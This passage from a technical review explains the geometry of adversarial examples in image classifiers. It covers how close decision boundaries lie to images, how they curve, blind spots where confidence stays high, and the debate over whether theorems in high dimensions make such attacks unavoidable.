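The difference between random and chosen changes depends on a margin that does not shrink as dimensions are added. Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this with two half-balls whose flat faces meet or sit apart across the boundary. When there is a gap between the faces, the chance that a random change flips the decision falls exponentially with dimension. When the faces touch, that chance settles at a constant, because in *n* dimensions a typical point is about 1/√*n* from the boundary and a random step of length 1 moves it about that far towards or away from the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, both distances are about 0.018. A margin of 0.1 is more than five times that, so random steps of this length rarely cross the boundary, but a chosen step of the same length still can.

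These models assume that the data lie in a ball and that no region of it holds vastly more data than it would if the data were spread evenly. Photographs probably lie near a much thinner set, and may violate this assumption so badly that the formulas give no useful limit. Sutton and colleagues prove a general version without the assumption, but its limits depend on how the images are distributed around the boundary.

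They therefore tested real networks. For three collections of small images, they trained a separate network on each pair of classes. They moved each image along its gradient in up to 256 steps and recorded the smallest length that changed the label. Then they tried 2,000 random changes at set multiples of that length. They repeated the comparison on two networks pretrained on ImageNet. Of the images that moving along the gradient could flip, the last three columns of the table give the share that at least one random change also flipped. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

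| Test images | Numbers per image | Flipped by a chosen change | Flipped by noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
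| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

On the task of telling airplanes from cats, the average attack had an L2 norm of about 1.2. Noise with ten times that norm changes each pixel value by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes a picture very grainy, but a person could still recognise most of the airplanes and cats. At that noise level, the classifier's decision on more than half of the flippable CIFAR-10 images stayed the same in all 2,000 tries.

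However, the random changes succeeded far more often than they would if the boundary were flat and lay at the recorded distance. By the formula, 2,000 tries at ten times that distance should flip fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 1,000, but they flipped 41 per cent. One likely reason is that the attack searched only along the gradient at the original image, so it may have missed a closer part of the boundary. If a flat boundary lay at about 0.6 of the recorded distance, about one in 2,000 random changes should cross it. Boundaries may also curve around the image, so that random changes can reach them in more directions.

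Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training. The resulting networks were not much harder to attack and were considerably less accurate.

### Measuring the boundary in fifty directions

Paiton and colleagues measured how close the decision boundary is and in how many directions. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest change that produced any wrong label. It then repeated the search, with each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions. Every altered pixel had to stay within the valid range. The 50 directions define a flat 50-dimensional slice through input space, centred on the image.

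The boundary could still be far away between these 50 directions, as the edge of a star is between its notches. To check, the researchers drew 100 random directions within each slice, and also within the smaller slices defined by the first few directions. Along each one, they located the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it. The optimiser may miss the shortest change, so the distances along the 50 directions are upper limits.

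Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked images to the training set. The table shows how many of the 100 images had no boundary within the given L2 distance along the first, fifth and tenth directions found. The figures are the accuracies they report divided by the networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training and distance | First direction | Fifth | Tenth |
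|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 54 | 83 | 88 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 72 | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial, 1 | 40 | 72 | 81 |
| Adversarial, 2 | 3 | 15 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, the nearest boundary was typically a little more than 0.1 away. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each number by about half a brightness level. Two CIFAR-10 training images are 19.0 apart on average, so a typical image is well over a hundred times closer to a wrong answer than to another typical image. Every image had a boundary within 0.5 in each of the first ten directions.

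The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, with most of the increase in the first few. Within a slice, the boundary usually lay at similar distances in random directions, though for a minority of images it was much further away between the directions that defined the slice. They conclude that the boundary surrounds an image closely over large, continuous regions, and they reject an earlier proposal that sharp spikes of the wrong class explain adversarial examples. But they counted only boundary points that were still valid images. For the ordinary network, that could be as few as 40 per cent of the sampled directions, and the boundary may be much further away in the others.

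The optimiser found 50 perpendicular directions that reach the boundary for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary must bend. In a linear classifier with ten classes, an image's own region meets at most nine rival regions, each along one flat surface. A change perpendicular to all nine of the directions that lead straight to those surfaces would run parallel to the surfaces and never reach them.

The result may also explain why random noise succeeds at shorter lengths than a flat boundary would allow. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions puts about 13 per cent of its length into a 50-dimensional slice. If the boundary were at the same distance *r* in every direction of that slice, noise about eight times as long as *r* would reach it, assuming the noise's other components made no difference. Noise of that length would hardly ever cross a single flat boundary at distance *r*. In Sutton and colleagues'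 experiments, random changes began to succeed often at between five and ten times the length of the attack, which fits this explanation. However, they used different networks and a weaker attack, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Fifty directions are less than 2 per cent of the total, and Paiton and colleagues stopped there because finding more would have taken too much computation. On MNIST the boundary was close in fewer directions, and the optimiser found fewer than 30 for more than 95 per cent of the digits. In the ordinary network, a change of length 2 left only about 2 per cent of the labels unchanged along the first direction, but about 85 per cent along the fifth. That share rises much faster than it does on CIFAR-10, although Paiton and colleagues call the two sets of results largely consistent. Part of the difference may arise because most pixels in a scanned digit are almost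 fully black or white, so many changes would push them outside the valid range.

### How the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. On a curve, it is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits best at a given point. A surface can bend differently in different directions. A saddle, for example, curves up from front to back and down from side to side. In 3,072 dimensions, each point on the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

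Curvature requires a smooth surface, and a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at corners. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks that replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of similar shape. They measured the curvature for 50 images in ten directions each and found both positive and negative values at every boundary point. In the ordinary network the average tended to be negative, which means the boundary bent away from the image in some directions more strongly than it bent towards the image in others. The boundary curved more in the slices the optimiser had found than in random slices, so a random slice would understate the curvature an attacker can exploit.

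Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further from the images and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four percentage points. It also made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. If near-linearity were enough to cause adversarial examples, a flatter boundary should have made the network easier to attack. A boundary that is both flatter and further away fits Qin and colleagues' approach, in which networks can be nearly linear and still resist attack.

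Training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than network architecture did. With ordinary training, a 50-layer network and a wider, 70-layer one had similar boundary distances. With adversarial training, the two networks' distances were closer to each other than to those of either ordinary network. Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes lay nearby. The mix of neighbouring classes became more even for eight of the ten classes in the 50-layer network, but for only six in the larger one.

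High accuracy evidently does not keep the boundary away from the images, since the ordinary networks were more accurate and had nearer boundaries. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) reports a result that seems at first to point the other way. It compares networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Among the networks designed for images, those near the best test accuracy had roughly the least boundary close to the training data. To measure this, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko picked random points in small cubes around the training images, ran a fast gradient sign attack from each point, and counted how often a change of about 0.0025 per number was enough to flip the label. A higher count means that more of the boundary passes through those cubes.

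Burfitt and colleagues describe the amount of boundary as inversely proportional to accuracy, which is too strong. In the space between classes, the amount of boundary generally rose with dropout, even where accuracy was improving. Their results for simpler, fully connected networks varied from one collection to another. Their findings are compatible with those of Paiton and colleagues because they measured the amount of boundary near random points within each cube, not the distance from the image to its nearest boundary, and a network can have little boundary around its images overall but still have some very close to each one.

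### Why flat pictures of the boundary mislead

Many published figures show decision regions as coloured patches with data points scattered over them. A program usually makes these figures by projecting images from thousands of dimensions onto two and colouring the background by label. Images that land on the same spot may have different labels, so the background has no single correct colour. A point drawn well inside a patch may be very close to the boundary in a direction the projection removed.

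A cross-section avoids this by showing only inputs in one flat slice. Paiton and colleagues put the image at the centre, draw one axis along a direction from their search, and choose the other so that the slice contains the furthest boundary point they found. Each point in the plot is then a single input that the network can classify. They shade the areas where pixel values would be invalid.

The choice of slice still determines what the picture shows. If a flat boundary lies 0.1 from an image in 3,072 dimensions, a slice through the image and the nearest boundary point shows the boundary 0.1 away. In a slice through the image along two random directions, the same boundary typically appears about 4 away, and a viewer would conclude that the image was very safe. Both pictures are accurate, but only a deliberate search can find the slices in which the boundary comes close, so a cross-section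 needs a label explaining how its axes were chosen.

Clipping altered pixels makes counts of independent attack directions unreliable. Many researchers clip pixels to keep them in the valid range, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This changes the direction of the alteration, so directions that started out perpendicular no longer are. Paiton and colleagues repeated, on 100 MNIST images, a 2017 method by Tramèr and colleagues for counting perpendicular attack directions, and found that no pair was exactly perpendicular after clipping.

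### Large changes that leave confidence intact

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same answer and confidence after the picture has become something else. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues studied this through level sets in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023). The level set for "goose" at 95 per cent contains every input to which the network gives "goose" a probability of exactly 95 per cent.

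At almost any point, a small move along the gradient changes the confidence, while a small move perpendicular to it has almost no effect. In a space with *d* dimensions, *d* − 1 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient. An ImageNet network that takes 150,528 numbers has 150,527 such directions, so a picture can be altered slightly in many ways while barely affecting the confidence.

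Balasubramanian and colleagues use directions perpendicular to the gradient to turn one picture into another, such as a goose into a Scottish terrier. At each step they subtract the current image from the target, remove the part of the difference that lies along the gradient, and move a fraction of the way along what remains. The boundary and the level sets curve, so even a perpendicular step can lower the confidence slightly. A small correction along the gradient, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, raises it again. The procedure stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

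With a standard ResNet-50, the goose image gradually turned into a terrier while the network kept giving "goose" a very high probability. The researchers then randomly chose five images from five ImageNet classes and used each as a source with every other image as a target. The final images were almost indistinguishable from their targets, yet the network still gave them the source's label with high confidence. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did the same, although faint traces of the source sometimes remained in the images.

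The linear score suggests why the result can look so much like its target. The difference between two CIFAR-10 images typically has length 19.0. If it were unrelated to *w*, only about 1/55 of that length, or 0.34, would lie along *w*. Removing that part would leave an image with exactly the source's score, about one and a half brightness levels per pixel value away from the target. Real differences between classes are somewhat related to the gradient, so the part removed is probably larger in practice.

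The final picture of the terrier is also an adversarial example for the original photograph, since a slight change has turned "terrier" into a confident "goose". The two failures are closely related because both can occur where the region for another class passes very near an image. A small change to the image can then produce the wrong label, and a path that starts deep inside the other region can come very close to the image without leaving that region.

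More surprisingly, when Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the goose and its altered terrier in every proportion, the confidence in "goose" stayed high along the whole straight line between the two pictures. This held for targets from many classes, so they describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with the source at its centre and a straight arm reaching towards each target. The confidence fell quickly when they extended the line even slightly past the altered picture, so the arms end abruptly. The network therefore cannot be linear over that whole distance, because a level set in a two-class linear classifier is a flat plane, and a line within it could go on indefinitely.

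The straight high-confidence paths from a source picture to altered ones could be extremely thin, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined the triangle formed by a source and two altered pictures. In adversarially trained networks, confidence stayed high over a substantial part of such triangles. By pushing the decision boundary away from each training image, adversarial training may therefore enlarge the set of pictures that a network wrongly treats as the same.

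Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed on MNIST that a network built to resist small changes to an image can also miss changes that matter. One defence came with a proof that, for 87 per cent of the digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the network's answer. But a change of that size can turn some digits into others. When Tramèr and colleagues made changes within the limit that altered which digit people saw, the network's agreement with human readers fell to 60 per cent.

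## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Every ordinarily trained network measured so far has had a decision boundary very close to its images, but a better network might keep the boundary further away. In 2018 several research groups published theorems suggesting that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in thousands of dimensions. Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about whether photographs meet the theorems' assumptions.

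### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. In 500-dimensional space, half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to work out which sphere a point is on, and it needs only the point's distance from the centre to do so.

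They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then moved random points step by step in the direction that raised the loss, rescaling each point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

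In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary looked almost perfect, a circle about halfway between the two spheres. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a weight and checks whether the total exceeds 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer sphere, so the network makes no errors if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. If one weight is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere along that axis gets a total of 1.2, and the network classifies it as outer. But a random point's length is spread across all 500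 axes, so weights that are too high and too low cancel out. Trained on a million points, this network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than 60 per cent of its weights were outside the correct range.

The same network reached a perfect solution when it was given a fresh sample at every training step. But ordinary training does not reliably preserve such a solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started with all weights correct and continued training, the average loss fell, yet the attack could find errors again within 1,000 steps.

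### How close the nearest error must be

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier on this task, the share of the inner sphere it misclassifies limits the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error. This distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole.

In 500 dimensions, a typical point on the unit sphere is only about 0.10 from a polar cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so most points are close to the equator. The cap starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. In three dimensions, a cap with the same share starts at a height of 0.98, far from most of the globe.

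This distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. Reaching 0.30 would take an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and in all of them the average distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. The first ReLU network was slightly further from it. If its error rate was one in 10 million, the best possible arrangement of errors would have made the average distance 0.23, and the measured average was 0.18.

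The theorem ties robustness to accuracy. On the spheres, a classifier can greatly increase the distance to the nearest error only by making far fewer errors. The theorem does not make errors inevitable, since a classifier that makes none has none nearby.

The link between error rate and distance to the nearest error is weaker for real images. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST that misread 0.7 per cent of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors at the far end of the most variable direction are far from most digits. The network's errors were therefore about five times closer than its error rate required.

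### A guarantee for the cube of images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to a classifier with no errors. They consider a class of images inside the cube of possible images, and a classifier that gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. For a random image of the class, with probability at least

1 − *U*·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

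either the classifier already gets the image wrong or some change with an L2 norm of at most ε makes it wrong. *U* is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has *U* = 1, and one confined to a hundredth of it has *U* of at least 100. The formula printed in 2018 has 2π in the exponent, a typing error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.

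The proof uses concentration of measure. The part of the cube with other labels takes up at least half of the volume, so nearly every point in the cube is within a short distance of it. Only the few remaining points are safe. If a class's density never exceeds *U*, the probability that a point drawn from that class is safe is at most *U* times the volume of the safe points.

For *U* = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π) is 0.043, and dividing by 2π gives 0.0069. So at least 99.3 per cent of the images are either already misclassified or within reach of an attack of length 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, such an attack changes each number by about 0.018, which is less than five brightness levels. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so the same attack length means a smaller change to each pixel in a larger image. For an ImageNet network that takes 150,528 numbers, the change is less than one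 brightness level.

However, *U* cannot be 1 in a useful problem, because if every class were spread evenly over the cube, nobody could tell them apart. Ten classes that divide the cube equally without overlapping have *U* = 10, which lowers the guarantee only to 93 per cent. But those classes touch, so a short step can move an image into a region that really belongs to another class. Shafahi and colleagues count the altered image as adversarial whenever the classifier's label differs from the original's true class, even if the new label is correct.

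Even a modest restriction on the data makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a class fills a box with sides of 0.9 instead of 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the box's volume is about 10^−141, so *U* is at least 10^140. The formula then gives no guarantee for ε below about 10, which is more than half the average distance between two CIFAR-10 training images.

The choice of norm also matters. The same formula covers changes limited in L-infinity norm, but at the common limit of 8/255 it gives a probability below zero, even for *U* = 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that this weakness comes mainly from the cube's geometry, since some sets do expand this slowly. For attacks that change a few pixel values by any amount, they prove a separate guarantee of 1 − 2*U*·exp(−*k*²/*d*), where *k* is the number of values changed and *d* the number of dimensions. With *U* = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values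 in a CIFAR-10 image is enough to change the classification of 99 per cent of images.

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but they proved that its only effect on the best robustness any classifier can achieve is to double every L2 length. The ordinary networks they trained on larger digits were much easier to attack. After adversarial training, the distance an attack needed roughly doubled with each doubling of the width, as the theorem predicts. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from how they were trained.

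Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the class more widely and lowers *U*, though they had no way to measure *U* for either dataset.

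### What each theorem assumes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument about errors on a sphere to any space with concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of such a space. Then at least half of the space must lie within some modest distance of an error. Otherwise, more than half would be further than that from every error, and concentration would put over 99 per cent of the space within that distance of this error-free region. The errors would then have to fit in the remaining space, which is less than 1 per cent. Applying concentration again shows that nearly all of the space is near an error.

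The result covers many spaces, including inputs made of *n* independent parts, where the number of parts an attacker has to change grows only in proportion to √*n*. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks on such inputs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left whether real images are concentrated to later work.

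Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator turns a list of random Gaussian numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. "Smooth" means that a small change to the latent vector changes the image only slightly. Gaussian space is concentrated, so if a classifier divides the latent vectors into two equally likely classes, at least 95 per cent of them are within a distance of 2 of the other class, however many coordinates they have. A typical latent vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10, so a step of 2 is fairly short. The smoother the generator, the less that step changes the image. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that some of these changes work against several accurate classifiers at once.

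| Result | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | What counts as an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two spheres | It makes some errors | A nearby point on the same sphere with the wrong label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | It makes some errors | A nearby input whose label is wrong for that input |
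| Shafahi and colleagues | A sphere or cube, with no extreme peak in class density | It gives the class at most half of the space | A nearby input whose label differs from the original's true class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | None on its design or accuracy | A nearby input whose label differs from the classifier's label for the original |

For small changes to photographs, these definitions usually agree, because the true class stays the same and the classifier usually labels the original photograph correctly. They disagree about a perfect classifier, which cannot have adversarial examples under the definition that Mahloujifar and colleagues use. Fawzi and colleagues count every point near the classifier's boundary as vulnerable, even where that boundary is a real border between classes.

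### Classes that take up almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, examined what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They call such data "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localized if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension.

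Pal and colleagues prove that some localisation is necessary for robustness. Suppose a classifier is right on at least a share 1 − δ of the data, even after any change with an L2 norm of up to ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its data in a set with volume at most *C*·exp(−*n*ε), where *n* is the number of dimensions and *C* is the volume of the region that receives that class's label. The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from just inside the region's boundary. The region's robustly classified points all lie in the remainder, which is small because in high dimensions even a thin layer contains almost all of the volume.

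This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, a class that fills a ball out to nine-tenths of its radius still takes up only about 10^−141 of the ball's volume. A tiny volume therefore shows only that a theorem requiring evenly spread data does not apply.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists when the classes are both localised and separated. Localisation alone is not enough, because all the classes could occupy the same tiny set. Suppose each class is localised on its own set, and hardly any of its probability lies within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then label everything within ε of a set with that set's class, and a change of length ε will rarely alter a correct answer.

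Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere. One class occupies a small cap, out to a distance of 0.1 from its centre, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class rises without limit towards the centre, so that every distance between 0 and 0.1 is equally likely. A step of length 0.01 can then take only a tenth of the class over the rim, so a classifier with a flat boundary there is robust. If the first class were also spread evenly, a tiny step would take most of its points out, because almost all the area of a high-dimensional cap is near its rim. The theorem about spheres does not guarantee adversarial examples in this case because the peak density is infinite.

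The argument of Fawzi and colleagues can still hold when images are localised in pixel space, since a smooth generator can produce images that lie on an extremely thin set but are still close to images of other classes. The argument is weaker when the classes are well separated. A generator that maps one continuous cloud of latent vectors to well-separated classes must change its output quickly somewhere between them, so a short latent step there may change the image a great deal.

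Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for such data, but not that training will find one. Their proof doesn't contradict other researchers' results showing that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Some researchers have tried to estimate concentration from real images. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several methods that use such estimates to calculate how robust a classifier could be on a given collection. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind used only small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and did not test how resolution affects the results.

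They therefore assembled three collections of large images and shrank copies of each image to several sizes. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

They first measured localisation with the boxes described earlier. The food photographs and generated pictures behaved much like the seeds. As image width increased from 32 to 96 pixels, the typical side of a class's box fell from 0.44 to 0.10 for food and from 0.28 to 0.07 for generated pictures. Much of this shrinkage affected each collection as a whole. The typical side of the box around all the food photographs, for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.16. But the class boxes shrank faster, so the classes also became more localised relative to the data around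 them.

Given these boxes, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for changes of realistic size. In the attacks described below, the average squared change per number was mostly 0.0001 or less. For changes that small, the guarantee rises above zero only if a class's box has a typical side of more than 0.999. The boxes may understate the true spread of each class, but they would have to do so by an enormous margin for the guarantee to rise above zero.

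Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks, since neither the impossibility theorems nor the positive result settled the question. They did not test whether the classes are well separated, which they consider generally intractable for real images. They used four versions of each of four network designs, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that clean up the image first, by JPEG compression or with an AI denoiser. Each version had a separate network for each collection at each width (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels), making 192 networks. For each network, they used projected gradient descent to find the smallest change they could that fooled it on each image. They then recorded the average squared change per number in the image that was enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

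As the width increased from 64 to 400, this squared change for the most robust network at each size fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases.

The result looks different when the change is measured by its total length, the L2 norm. Multiplying the average squared change by the number of dimensions and taking the square root gives this length. The table shows both measures for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

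| Collection and measure | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, brightness levels per number | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Seeds, L2 norm | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food, brightness levels per number | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food, L2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures, brightness levels per number | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generated pictures, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

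For seeds and food, the L2 distance an attack needed to reach the boundary was more than two and a half times as large at the largest image size as at the smallest, even though each pixel needed a smaller change.

Going from 64 to 400 pixels across multiplies the number of dimensions by 39. If the larger pictures merely repeated each pixel in a block, as in the enlarged digits, the best achievable L2 distance would grow 6.25 times and the change per number would stay the same. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, a fixed L2 length would suffice at every size and the average squared change would fall 39-fold. The seed and food results fall between these two cases. Since the scenes are the same, distances between the pictures should also grow about 6.25 times. Relative to those distances, the boundary came closer by a factor of about 2.4.

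Across the other designs, the result depended on both the collection and the network. For food pictures, the L2 length of the attack was greater at 400 pixels than at 64 for all sixteen combinations of design and defence. For generated pictures, it rose for every version of EfficientNet and of a network built on CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with captions, but fell for almost every version of MobileNet and ResNet-50. A geometric limit that applies to all classifiers cannot explain why the same pictures moved closer to the decision boundary for some networks and farther from it for others. The measured lengths are upper limits on the distance to the boundary, because a better attack might find shorter changes.

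The experiment supports a narrower claim than its summary suggests. At higher resolution, a smaller change to each pixel was enough to fool these networks, but the total change often had to be larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from geometry, the images or the networks.

### Forcing a chosen wrong answer

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular label chosen in advance rather than any wrong label. If the region for every label takes up at least a share *V* of the cube, a targeted attack can reach the chosen region by going about √(ln(1/*V*)/π) further than an untargeted attack. This extra distance is 0.86 for ten regions of equal size and 1.48 for 1,000. It does not grow with dimension, so the extra change per pixel becomes negligible as the number of pixels increases.

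The theorem assumes the same bound on class density that the localisation measurements undermine. It also assumes that no label's region shrinks towards nothing as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the second assumption is reasonable for an accurate classifier, but they did not measure the regions.

In the experiments, targeted attacks required larger changes to the image than untargeted ones, but not prohibitively larger. At 64 pixels, averaged over target labels, the changes had to be nearly twice as long in all three collections. At 400 pixels, they were 1.5 times as long for seeds and 1.6 times as long for food. For generated pictures, the ratio fell and then returned to almost 2, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical error in measuring such tiny changes.

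They also report that the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrinks with resolution, but they again measure it as squared change per number. In L2 norm, the extra length a targeted attack needed on food images grew with resolution from about 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem would give about 1.0 at every resolution for thirty regions of equal size. The food regions may be very unequal in size, or the theorem may not describe real photographs at all. The hardest target labels required changes up to about two and a half times as long as an untargeted attack, but every combination of starting class and target label was within practical reach.

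## Is the cause the data, the network or a mismatch with human perception?

A classifier can work in thousands of dimensions and still have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier on images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels on the right about equally. The smallest change that flips its answer turns a black right half grey and then white, at which point a person would change their answer too. If high dimension alone doesn't explain why a network's decision boundary lies so close to photographs, the cause could be patterns in the data, the way networks learn from them, or a difference between what networks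 and people respond to.

### Boundaries that lean over the data

If all photographs of cats and dogs lie on a tabletop, with the cats at one end and the dogs at the other, an upright sheet of glass across the middle separates them. If the sheet tilts about the line where it meets the table until it is almost flat, every photograph is still on the correct side, but the sheet now passes just above the cats and just below the dogs. A tiny vertical move then takes any photograph across. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. The training images do not vary vertically, so they give no reason to prefer an upright sheet.

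Real data vary at least a little in every direction, so tilting does change some labels. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 along the table and a much smaller variance *v* in the vertical direction. Tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂, both measured from upright, changes a share of the labels equal to

(1/π)·[arctan(√*v*·tan θ₂) − arctan(√*v*·tan θ₁)].

If *v* is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2 per cent of the labels and brings it about six times closer to the data. Tilting it from 9 to 89 degrees changes 1.8 per cent of the labels and brings it 57 times closer.

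Tanay and Griffin give two reasons why training might tilt a boundary. A direction in which images vary little may still carry some information about the class, so using it improves accuracy. Or the training set may contain accidental patterns along that direction, and fitting them doesn't help a classifier on new images. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the boundary tilted strongly when there was too little regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting such patterns.

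The mathematics and these experiments cover only linear classifiers, which may fail for different reasons than deep networks do. Tanay and Griffin point out that fooling a linear classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s takes a visible change, which resembles the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Accidental patterns also cannot fully explain the failures, because they should differ from one training set to the next, and Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained on different images shared weak spots.

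### Many directions off the data manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on the number of directions that lead away from the data. This number, the codimension of the data manifold, is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold. If photographs of cats formed a 20-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10, the codimension would be 3,052. A small change in a random direction would then have only about 8 per cent of its length along the surface.

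To resist every change of length ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the data manifold. A tube around a one-dimensional curve in a room has three dimensions, and a tube around a 20-dimensional surface in CIFAR-10's space has all 3,072. Ordinary training examples lie on the surface and barely constrain the classifier in the rest of the tube. The altered copies used in adversarial training fill small balls around the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some simple settings these balls cover too little of the tube unless the training set is unrealistically large.

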